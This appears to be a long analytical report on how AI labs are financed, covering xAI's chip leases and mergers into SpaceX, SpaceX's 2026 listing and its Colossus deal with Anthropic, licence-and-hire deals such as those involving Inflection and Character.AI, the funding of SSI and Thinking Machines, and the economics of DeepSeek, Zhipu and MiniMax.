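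Valor arranged at least two deals of $5.4 billion each. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center* (2026) announced the earlier one, and Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* gives fuller terms for the February 2026 deal.

In the February deal, Valor's fund put $1.9 billion into a new company, and Apollo led lenders who supplied the other $3.5 billion at 7.375% interest. Nvidia is one of the fund's investors, so it helped fund the purchase of its own chips. The new company buys the chips from the manufacturer and leases them to xAI for five years. Under this "triple-net" lease, xAI also pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance. The rent goes to the lenders first, and Valor's investors get what is left, plus the chips when the lease ends.

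The lenders have first claim on the chips and the rent. Because the chips belong to the new company, xAI's other creditors should not be able to take them if xAI goes bankrupt. Valor's investors can lose their $1.9 billion but normally owe nothing more. After the merger, SpaceX also guaranteed the lease, which helps explain why this debt cost much less than xAI's 12.5% notes.

The next table shows how well the chips alone would protect the lenders if the vehicle repaid the loan in equal yearly instalments of about $860 million, including interest.

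| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value if they lose a fifth of their cost each year | Chips' value if it halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.90 billion | $4.32 billion | $2.70 billion |
| 2 | $2.25 billion | $3.24 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 3 | $1.55 billion | $2.16 billion | $0.68 billion |
| 4 | $0.80 billion | $1.08 billion | $0.34 billion |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | $0.17 billion |

The resale value of the chips doesn't affect the lenders as long as xAI pays its rent. Suppose xAI stops paying after two years and SpaceX can't honour its guarantee. If the chips have lost a fifth of their original cost each year, selling them would repay the lenders in full and leave $0.99 billion for Valor's investors. If their value has halved each year, the lenders would lose $0.90 billion and Valor's investors would get nothing from the sale. Slower repayment would increase the lenders' loss.

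Because of the guarantee, the lenders rely mostly on SpaceX, and its shareholders carry much of the risk that the chips age too fast. Other companies are adopting the method. In August 2026, Nvidia and six Wall Street firms planned financing vehicles that could each issue tens of billions of dollars of debt against computing equipment, according to Fortune (2026).

### Two mergers with Musk on both sides

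In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, by exchanging shares. Musk, who controlled both companies, valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt. X's owners therefore received 29% of the combined company, and xAI's investors kept 71%.

xAI gained an advertising business and a constant supply of posts for Grok, but also took on X's debt. The $33 billion was close to what X's shareholders had put in when Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Fidelity, one of those shareholders, had since marked down its stake by more than two thirds. If X's shares had really been worth only $10 billion, a fair exchange would have given its owners 11%. No outside buyer tested either value, so it is hard to know whether xAI's investors overpaid.

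SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, again with shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips*. Those valuations gave xAI's investors a fifth of the combined company. According to press reports, they received 0.1433 SpaceX shares, priced at $526.59 each, for every xAI share. SpaceX split each share into five in May, which makes the merger price $105.32 per new share.

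The table below shows the holding of an investor who owned 1% of xAI just before its merger with X. It leaves out the shares xAI sold to others between the two mergers, which would make a real holding roughly a tenth smaller.

| Date | Holding | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the merger with X | 1% of xAI | $0.80 billion |
| After the merger with X, March 2025 | 0.71% of xAI and X | $0.80 billion |
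| After the merger with SpaceX, February 2026 | 0.14% of SpaceX | $1.77 billion |
| At SpaceX's listing price, June 2026 | 0.13% of SpaceX | $2.27 billion |

On these figures, an early xAI investor did well, while someone who bought in January 2026 made little or nothing from the merger itself. Both swapped most of their stake in an AI lab for one in rockets and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. That made their investment safer, because Starlink and related services had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI division had an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

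SpaceX's earlier shareholders took on those losses and the debts of xAI and X. In March SpaceX borrowed $20 billion without pledging any assets and used part of it to repay the 12.5% notes and most of the other old loans. The interest rate on the new loan is between 0.75 and 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate.

### The June 2026 listing

SpaceX priced its listing at $135 a share on 11 June. It initially sold 555.6 million shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), which comes to $75.0 billion. The banks then bought another 83.3 million under an option in their contract. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion from all these shares, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). At $135 each, the shares come to $86.25 billion, and the difference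 is probably the banks' fee.

The listing valued SpaceX at about $1.75 trillion, or 94 times its 2025 revenue. The shares reached $211 within days but had fallen by about half by early August, according to Fortune (2026). That left them below the listing price and close to the merger price, so xAI's investors had gained almost nothing since February. By October the price had recovered to about $146, based on an estimate of what it would cost Musk to give every American child one share (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

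The AI division's results changed quickly over the year. The prospectus covers the period to March 2026. Later figures come from SpaceX's quarterly results, as reported by SiliconANGLE, Fortune, Gerut and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| AI division, $ billion | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
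|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.20 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Operating result | −6.36 | −2.47 | −1.26 | about +1 |
| Capital spending | 12.73 | 7.72 | 15.8 | 16.44 |

The third-quarter profit is an estimate, calculated by subtracting Starlink's operating profit from SpaceX's and assuming the rocket business lost as much as it had in the previous quarter.

Profit is a poor guide to cash spending here, because SpaceX spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. If everything the division bought in the third quarter lasts five years, it will add about $0.8 billion to costs in each of the next 20 quarters. Another quarter of building at the same pace would add about another $0.8 billion per quarter. The whole company burned $16 billion in the second quarter on revenue of $7.8 billion, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*.

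The money from the listing would cover a little over five quarters of the AI division's capital spending at the third-quarter pace. Analysts cited by Gerut expect SpaceX's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

Most of the growth in AI revenue came from Anthropic, a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at the first Colossus site. The next month's prospectus described a larger deal, for about 325,000 Nvidia chips across both sites. Anthropic would pay a lower rate at first, then $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At the full rate, SpaceX would receive $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what Grok, X and the rest of the AI division had earned in the first quarter.

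Those terms are out of date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found that Anthropic has since agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion. The monthly payment rises to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once the fixed periods in the two agreements end, in January and March 2027.

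In its accounts, SpaceX attributes 34.5% of third-quarter revenue to an unnamed "Customer B". Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That share comes to $5.03 billion, or two thirds of the AI division's revenue. It almost equals the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing that quarter, so SpaceX was probably the main supplier and was earning a premium on chips that xAI had bought for Grok.

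Renting out spare chips during a shortage is good business, but it is a less encouraging sign for SpaceX's AI business. If Grok had enough paying customers to fill both sites, SpaceX would have had little reason to rent so much of them to a rival. The rival can also use the rented chips to improve its models and take more of Grok's customers. SpaceX says it still has enough computing for its own models and was training the next Grok at Colossus II.

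Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX's lawyers told American regulators in June that if the deal ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but much less plausible in a downturn. If Anthropic left as early as it can, SpaceX would have received at most about $31 billion by the end of May 2027, around a quarter of the headline amount.

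SpaceX's own commitments last much longer. It owes five years of rent on the chips in Valor's vehicles. According to a headline carried in 杨's *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, Musk said in October that SpaceX had completed another $40 billion of debt financing for chips, mostly in bonds it can repay early. SpaceX now faces the same risk with Anthropic as Anthropic does with its own customers.

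### Owning or renting

A company that owns its data centres avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin, can decide how fast to build, and can borrow against the equipment or rent it out. It also bears the loss if better chips reduce the equipment's value.

A hypothetical data centre costs $10 billion, lasts five years and costs $0.5 billion a year to run. Owning it costs $12.5 billion in total, before interest, while renting the same capacity at $3.5 billion a year costs $17.5 billion. But if market rents halve after two years, a lab that renews its lease each year pays only $12.25 billion. Owning also becomes expensive if the lab needs only half the capacity and can't find a tenant for the rest.

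A lab that signs a five-year lease at a fixed price also loses most of this flexibility, and it doesn't own the chips at the end. The risk therefore depends more on the length of the commitment than on who owns the data centre. Anthropic's long contracts carry much of the same risk as xAI's data centres, and its agreement with SpaceX is safer for Anthropic mainly because it will soon be able to cancel.

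Owning its data centres has worked well for xAI so far. It built quickly during a shortage, and when Grok didn't need all the chips, a rival paid a high price for them. But that result covers only a few months of very strong demand. SpaceX also had a profitable satellite business that lenders could rely on, which most data-centre owners lack. Musk said in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centres, according to 杨.

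### A software share, a landlord or a stake in Musk's companies

Very little of SpaceX resembles a software company. Excluding Customer B, the AI division had about $2.5 billion of revenue in the third quarter. That includes revenue from Grok, computing rented to Google, advertising on X and sales from Cursor, a coding-software company SpaceX had recently bought. The prospectus estimates that the market for AI business applications could be worth $22.7 trillion a year, but SpaceX has hardly entered it.

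The AI division's current revenue looks more like that of an infrastructure company. Investors in pipelines or toll roads usually pay for income that is fairly predictable for decades, but SpaceX's biggest tenant can leave within months. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argued that the building programme also needs customers outside the technology sector. The listing price was 94 times revenue and depended on businesses that barely existed, including orbital data centres, which SpaceX hopes to start launching as early as 2028.

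Musk's control makes the third description the most accurate, especially for xAI's original investors. They invested in an AI lab and within two years owned part of a social network and a rocket company, on terms set between companies that Musk controlled. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that the listing relied on growth expectations and "investor servility to Musk". After the listing, Musk was due to hold 82.4% of SpaceX's votes, enough to choose the whole board. Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor, was due to join the board committee that oversees pay and nominations. Valor's fund collects rent from SpaceX on the chip leases, so Gracias has an interest on both sides of them.

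Musk's incentives also differ from those of an investor in an AI lab. One billion of his shares vest only if SpaceX reaches set market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million, which replaced an award from xAI, depend on market value and on data centres away from Earth.

SpaceX disclosed in its third-quarter report that it is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company. SpaceX's other shareholders could not outvote Musk, but Tesla's would have more say over the terms than xAI's did, because he does not hold a majority of Tesla's votes.

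## Labs valued for their researchers: Inflection, Character.AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

xAI's early investors got out of a loss-making lab by exchanging their shares for SpaceX's. Most labs have no richer sister company to merge with. In 2024 three of them, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, made licence-and-hire deals, in which a large technology company hires a start-up's leading staff and pays to license its technology without buying the company. Investors had backed all three mainly because of who worked there. Within a year they were paying much higher prices for new labs of the same kind, and two of these, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, raised billions of dollars before they had any revenue.

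### Three labs that gave up their independence

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company raised $225 million, then another $1.3 billion in 2023 at a $4 billion valuation. It promoted its chatbot, Pi, as nicer and more reliable than rival bots, but Suleyman said the company had not found an effective business model, according to Daily Maverick (2024). In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees.

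Adept, founded by researchers from OpenAI and Google, was building AI agents for office work. It raised $65 million in 2022 and $350 million a year later, according to Adept, at a valuation of just over $1 billion. Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several other co-founders in June 2024. Adept said that developing both general-purpose models and a product would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising", according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024).

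Character.AI had far more users than the other two. Its web service, where people chat with invented characters, was nearing 100 million monthly visits in March 2023. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company had raised $193 million, and in September 2023 it hoped to raise hundreds of millions more at a valuation above $5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). It was still valued at $1 billion when Google hired Shazeer, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of the 130 employees in August 2024.

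Sarah Wang of a16z, which invested in Character.AI in January 2023, told Latent Space that Shazeer's personal goal had always been artificial general intelligence. The chatbots were partly a way to fund that work and collect data. Character.AI couldn't raise enough to pay for both its users' computing and long-term research, but Google could offer Shazeer the computing without his having to raise money. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* says that by mid-2024 the cost of training had reduced the field to five "finalists", each with a very rich backer.

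### What the investors got back

The multiples in this table come from *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* (Silicon UK), *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) and *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Amazon's payment is an estimate based on the assumption that Amazon supplied all the money Adept and its investors received.

| Lab | Raised | Last valuation | Larger company paid | Investors' multiple |
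|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.525 billion | $4 billion | $650 million | 1.5 on the first round, 1.1 on the second |
| Adept | $414 million | about $1 billion | about $440 million | about 1.0 |
| Character.AI | $193 million | $1 billion | $2.7 billion | about 2.5 on the last round |

Inflection's multiples make the deal look better for investors than it was, because Microsoft's payment covered only part of them. Returning 1.5 times the $225 million investment and 1.1 times the $1.3 billion investment takes $1.77 billion, but Microsoft paid only $650 million, or 43 cents for each dollar invested. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* explains that Inflection added its own cash. If investors received the whole $1.77 billion in cash, about $1.1 billion of it was money that Inflection had not yet spent. Silicon UK says the multiples also count the shares that investors kept, in which case they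 received less cash.

Some of the parties had interests on both sides of the deal. Microsoft had invested in Inflection, so it may have received part of its own payment back. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, had co-founded Inflection, and was a partner at Greylock, a venture firm that had invested in Inflection.

Adept is the clearest example of how a liquidation preference works. This is the right of investors to get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid. If investors had owned half of Adept and someone had bought the whole company for $439 million, the investors would have received $219.5 million without a preference, or 53 cents for each dollar they had put in. With an ordinary preference, they could have taken back their full $414 million first, leaving $25 million for the founders and employees. Giving up the preference and taking half the proceeds would have earned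 them more only if the price had been above $828 million, since half of that is $414 million.

The actual division was almost the same. According to Albergotti, investors roughly recovered their $414 million and Adept received about $25 million. But Amazon didn't buy the company, so the preference may not have applied. American investment contracts commonly treat an exclusive licence of nearly all a company's technology as a sale, and Amazon's licence was non-exclusive. Albergotti writes that the founders arranged the repayment because they did not want their backers to lose money, and points out that Amazon could simply have hired the staff. Researchers who may want to start another company have good reason to treat investors well, but this protects investors less than a contract would and depends on the people who are leaving.

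Character.AI's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last round, so they didn't need a liquidation preference. For a16z, which had invested about 19 months earlier, that was a return of roughly 80% a year. The price valued the company at half of what it had hoped to be worth in 2023.

### What happened to the companies left behind

Inflection kept its technology and turned to helping businesses use language models. It no longer needed as much computing power and sought a partial refund from the cloud company CoreWeave, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most staff*. Adept kept about a third of its employees and continued selling agents based on its existing models.

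Character.AI stopped developing large language models because of the cost, according to Benzinga's *After Google's $2.7B Acquisition Of Founders And Staff*. The company said in its announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), that many more trained models had become available from others. Its interim chief executive told TechCrunch that the company had bought out every investor and belonged entirely to its employees.

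A year later, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that the company was discussing a sale or a new round at a valuation above $1 billion. By then it also faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm. Siegler (2026) reports in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* that Disney hired the company's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and much of its technical team in September 2026, and that the company filed for bankruptcy in October.

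Character.AI's bankruptcy auction ended in December. Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, that the service has 21 million user accounts, and that a court still has to approve the sale.

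The two bids come to about 2% of what Google paid in 2024. Siegler calls such deals a disaster, which is fair for Character.AI as a company. Its venture investors had already taken their profit, so the loss probably fell mostly on employees who still held shares. The low bids suggest the researchers were worth more than the product, though the lawsuits would have reduced its value even if Shazeer had stayed.

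### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Sutskever had helped invent many of the methods behind modern AI, and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 before changing sides. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe system able to do everything people can. It expects to build this system differently from today's language models, because Sutskever thinks they generalise poorly and that making them larger brings diminishing returns.

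In September 2024 SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees. In April 2025 it raised a reported $2 billion at $32 billion from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). If both valuations include the new money, the September investors' stakes were worth six times what they had paid, on paper, within seven months. In that time SSI had released no product or research results that outsiders could use to check the price.

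Gross left in mid-2025 to join Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy SSI. Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Nvidia made a much larger investment in July 2026, after an unusual look at SSI's secret research. The companies did not disclose the terms, but *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) put the amount at $5 billion. At SSI's old valuation of $32 billion, not counting the new money, that would have bought 13.5% of the company. Nvidia probably paid a higher price and received a smaller stake. It also gained a customer from a rival, since SSI had mainly used Google's chips until then.

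SSI expected its deal with Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia's decision to invest is some evidence of progress, since most investors in secret research see less of it than Nvidia did. But a chip maker can gain from a lab that trains enormous models even if nobody buys the models.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that SSI might be close to a first product and had raised $7 billion in total. The rounds above add up to $8 billion, so at least one of them was probably smaller than reported. SSI has not disclosed how its founders and investors divide voting power.

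### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 with a group of former colleagues. That summer it raised a $2 billion seed round at a $12 billion valuation. Murati reportedly has a board vote that outweighs those of all the other directors combined, and the founding team's shares carry 100 times the usual votes. An investor who disagrees with her can therefore do little except refuse to invest again.

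Thinking Machines' first product was Tinker, a service for adapting language models to a customer's own work. The lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, a year after the seed round. According to *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026), the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, and the company admits that it is not the best available. *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* (董) explains that Inkling's design draws on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and that Thinking Machines refined it with data generated by another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Borrowing published methods saves money, but investors had paid for some of the world's best-known researchers, whose first model ranked behind Claude, OpenAI's best models and some Chinese models in the company's own tests.

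Several of those researchers had already left. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 three more, including chief technology officer Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November 2026.

Thinking Machines still sought a higher valuation. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported in September that the lab was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion before new money. By November it was seeking $5 billion at that valuation. An earlier attempt to raise money at $50 billion had failed, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a machine-written news brief. At $40 billion, seed investors would have about 3.3 times their money on paper, before dilution from Nvidia's March investment.

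Nvidia was expected to supply about half of the new round (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*), so the valuation only partly reflects the judgement of purely financial investors. But it does show that a lab can survive losing several founders, at least while Murati and the chief scientist John Schulman, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, remain.

### Other billion-dollar beginnings

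Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026. This first round valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes another lab without a product that raised $1 billion over nine months and reached a valuation of $6 billion.

Such rounds are still unusual. The investment firm Jinqiu tracked 25 venture firms in the third quarter of 2026. According to Huxiu, the firms took part in 413 rounds with a median size of $24 million. Seven of those rounds were for model developers and averaged almost $700 million.

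### Why investors pay so much

Casado and Wang mainly argue that a lab quickly turns new money into a better model, which wins users and helps the lab raise more. Wang said a typical model developer spends about 80% of a funding round on computing. She also mentioned a company, which she could not name, that reached tens of millions of dollars in revenue within weeks of launching its product. Some good software companies needed seven years to reach that level.

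The labs in this section support the first half of the argument better than the second. Inflection, Character.AI and Thinking Machines all turned money into working models. None is known to have earned enough from those models to pay for the next one, and SSI has not tried to. Casado accepts part of this objection, saying that many model developers may be "borrowing against the future" to train their next model and would have to slow down if they couldn't raise another round.

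The sums are also small compared with the leaders' spending. If Thinking Machines spent 80% of its seed round on computing, that was $1.6 billion, or one month of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. Investors from Fidelity and Atreides Management made a similar point to Holmes in *Google, xAI and OpenAI Will Be Hard for Startups to Beat*, warning that new labs may be too late to catch up. Fidelity had an interest in saying so, since it owned shares in X, which merged with xAI. Wang counters that specialists can win, citing ElevenLabs, which has kept its lead in AI speech despite many competitors. Her argument supports labs with a narrow purpose better than it supports SSI, which wants to build something that can do everything.

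Investors also expect a large company to pay to hire the researchers if the lab fails. According to TBPN Digest's *sequoias ravi gupta ai researchers are structurally underpaid* (2025), Sequoia partner Ravi Gupta thought it logically coherent to back many strong research teams for this reason alone, but expected competition among investors to end the opportunity soon. Casado said on the podcast that venture firms were getting "really good outcomes" from such deals.

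The remaining argument is that missing a winner costs more than backing a loser. A fund that puts $100 million into a failed lab loses $100 million, but if it declines to put the same amount into a lab that later returns 20 times the investment, it misses a profit of $1.9 billion. This is true, but it would justify almost any price unless investors also estimate how likely the lab is to succeed.

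The next table covers a lab that either becomes worth $300 billion or fails, and assumes that later rounds halve the investor's stake. The last two columns give the chance of success needed for the investment to triple on average.

| Post-money valuation when the fund invests | Multiple if the lab succeeds | Chance needed if failure returns nothing | Chance needed if failure returns the money |
|---|---|---|---|
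| $5 billion (SSI, 2024) | 30 | 10% | 7% |
| $12 billion (Thinking Machines, 2025) | 12.5 | 24% | 17% |
| $45 billion (Thinking Machines, proposed 2026) | 3.3 | 90% | 86% |

A low price helps an investor much more than a likely rescue does. An investor can reasonably take a chance on somebody with Sutskever's record at a $5 billion valuation, but at $45 billion the investor has to be nearly certain of success or expect an exit far above $300 billion.

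### Are labs like sports teams?

Sequoia Capital, which has invested in SSI, compares AI labs with sports teams. Both have very rich companies or individuals behind them, and their stars can earn tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This fits Casado's remark that people a16z tried to hire for its own staff often had offers of around $10 million a year from elsewhere.

Sequoia Capital also names the main difference, which is that AI researchers have short contracts and can leave at any time. A football club usually receives a transfer fee when it loses a player under contract, but a lab normally gets nothing when a founder goes to a rival. California law also makes it nearly impossible for the lab to forbid the move. The lab's main hold over its staff is vesting, under which employees earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave early.

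In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays the lab something like a transfer fee for a whole team. About $30 million of the $650 million Microsoft paid Inflection was for giving up legal claims over the hiring. If Google's entire payment to Character.AI was for the roughly 30 people it hired, it paid about $90 million for each. But a buyer that wants only two or three people has little reason to pay the lab, and those people may be the ones who matter most.

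Sports teams are also easier to value. Anyone can watch the players every week, and a club that has a bad season keeps its supporters and usually its share of the television money. SSI's investors had to judge work that almost nobody outside the company had seen. Researchers also need far more equipment than athletes do, so a lab has large expenses beyond hiring the best ones.

### How much protection a rescue gives

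A return of 1.1 times is much better than losing everything, but it doesn't make a venture fund successful. Albergotti writes that Adept's investors "need big returns, not refunds". If a fund has 25 equal stakes and 24 of them return 1.1 times their cost, the last must still return almost 49 times its cost for the fund to triple its money. If the other 24 returned only half their cost, the last would have to return 63 times.

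The newest labs would also be more expensive to rescue. Google's $2.7 billion was more than enough to repay everyone who had invested in Character.AI, but would cover well under half of what SSI has raised. Larger deals are possible, as in 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive. But a lab that has already spent its money on computing can't do what Inflection did and add its reserves to the payout, and if demand for AI fell generally, fewer companies would be willing to buy.

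Competition authorities could also remove some of this protection. The Star's *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reports that the Federal Trade Commission examined whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid reporting a merger. The commission also sent Amazon questions about Adept. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that hiring Inflection's team counted as a merger, but allowed it because it found no serious harm to competition.

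Regulators face a difficult choice over whether to treat these deals as ordinary purchases. Doing so would stop large companies from using them to escape review, but the Federal Trade Commission itself argued in 2023 that talented people should be free to change jobs. Blocking the payments but not the hiring would leave investors with nothing while the large company still got the researchers.

### Compared with an ordinary seed round

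The next table compares Thinking Machines' first round with an invented but typical first round for a software company. The exit values assume that later rounds halve the investors' stake.

| | Software company | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $3 million | $2 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $15 million | $12 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 20% | 17% |
| Exit value needed for 10 times the money | $300 million | $240 billion |
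| Largest expense | Engineers' pay | Probably computing |

The founders sold about the same share of the company in each case. But the software investor needs an exit of a size that dozens of start-ups reach in a good year, while Thinking Machines would have to become worth more than almost any company venture funds have backed.

The software company's investors lose at most $3 million if its prototype fails. Thinking Machines' investors committed $2 billion and waited a year to see the lab's first model. By the time they learned that the model trailed the leaders, the lab was preparing to ask for $5 billion more.

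## Open-weight developers: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and Mistral

Thinking Machines could build on Chinese models because the developers of those models publish the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, usually without paying its developer. A rival may therefore give away a model almost as good as the ones that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic funded, a risk few software investors had to consider.

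### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips for its own research. The fund's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, started the lab in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. When DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, it had no venture investors expecting an exit.

R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published the weights and charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

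Much of the alarm came from reports that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, giving $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in the report that this covered only the final run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra computing that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the servers available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer had cost about $1.6 billion.

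OpenAI's research budget for 2024 was more than a thousand times the cost of one DeepSeek training run, but the two aren't comparable because the budget covered a whole company for a year. DeepSeek still found real savings by having V3 use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computing needed.

Nvidia's shareholders feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Demand rose instead, and the shares recovered within months. Investors in the labs had a similar scare. An Axios writer called DeepSeek a possible "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on frontier labs, but later conceded that OpenAI and Anthropic had since released much stronger models and greatly increased their revenue (*Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*). The worry returned when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026,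 by which time venture investors had far more money in OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two early listings in Hong Kong

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, and MiniMax had venture investors but went public much earlier than comparable American labs. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), and MiniMax followed a day later. Each raised more than half a billion dollars. According to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was $79 million, about a quarter of Zoom's revenue in the year before Zoom listed.

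The table compares Z.ai and MiniMax with Anthropic. The Chinese figures come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai's figures are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million | $16.29 billion |
| Direct cost of sales | $105 million | $96 million | $2.4 billion |
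| Gross margin | 26% | 18% | 85% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million | about $9.7 billion |
| Research and development per dollar of revenue | $2.23 | $2.55 | $0.60 |

Zhipu and MiniMax together spent about a sixteenth of what Anthropic spent on research, but their combined revenue was only a sixty-third of Anthropic's. The low prices that make their models attractive leave them little money to develop new ones. Computing makes up most of both companies' direct costs. MiniMax attributed the rise in its research spending mainly to cloud computing for training.

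Zhipu's overall margin fell from 50% a year earlier because it moved from installing models on customers' own machines, which had earned a 59% margin, to selling access over the internet. The online business made no gross profit in the first half of 2025 but reached a 24.6% margin a year later, helped by higher prices and cheaper inference.

MiniMax's margin nearly halved from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026, while its revenue more than doubled. The 34% figure is calculated by subtracting the first-half results from the full-year results for 2025. MiniMax compared the 17.9% with 12.1% a year earlier and credited more efficient infrastructure for the improvement.

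Zhipu held about $594 million of cash at the end of June. It had $331 million in bank loans and a six-month loss of $308 million. MiniMax had $1.3 billion of cash and investments, enough to cover more than two years of adjusted losses at its first-half rate.

MiniMax's shares rose to about eight times their listing price in March, then fell to about half of it by November. The company offered them at up to HK$165, according to a summary of its prospectus by saranormous, and sold them at that price. Securities Times' *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* reported that they peaked at HK$1,330 in March, fell quickly after the release of the company's M3 model in June, and closed at HK$87.40 on 25 November. The newspaper attributed the fall to larger losses, tougher competition, a shortage of computing power and the end of the lock-up on earlier shareholders.

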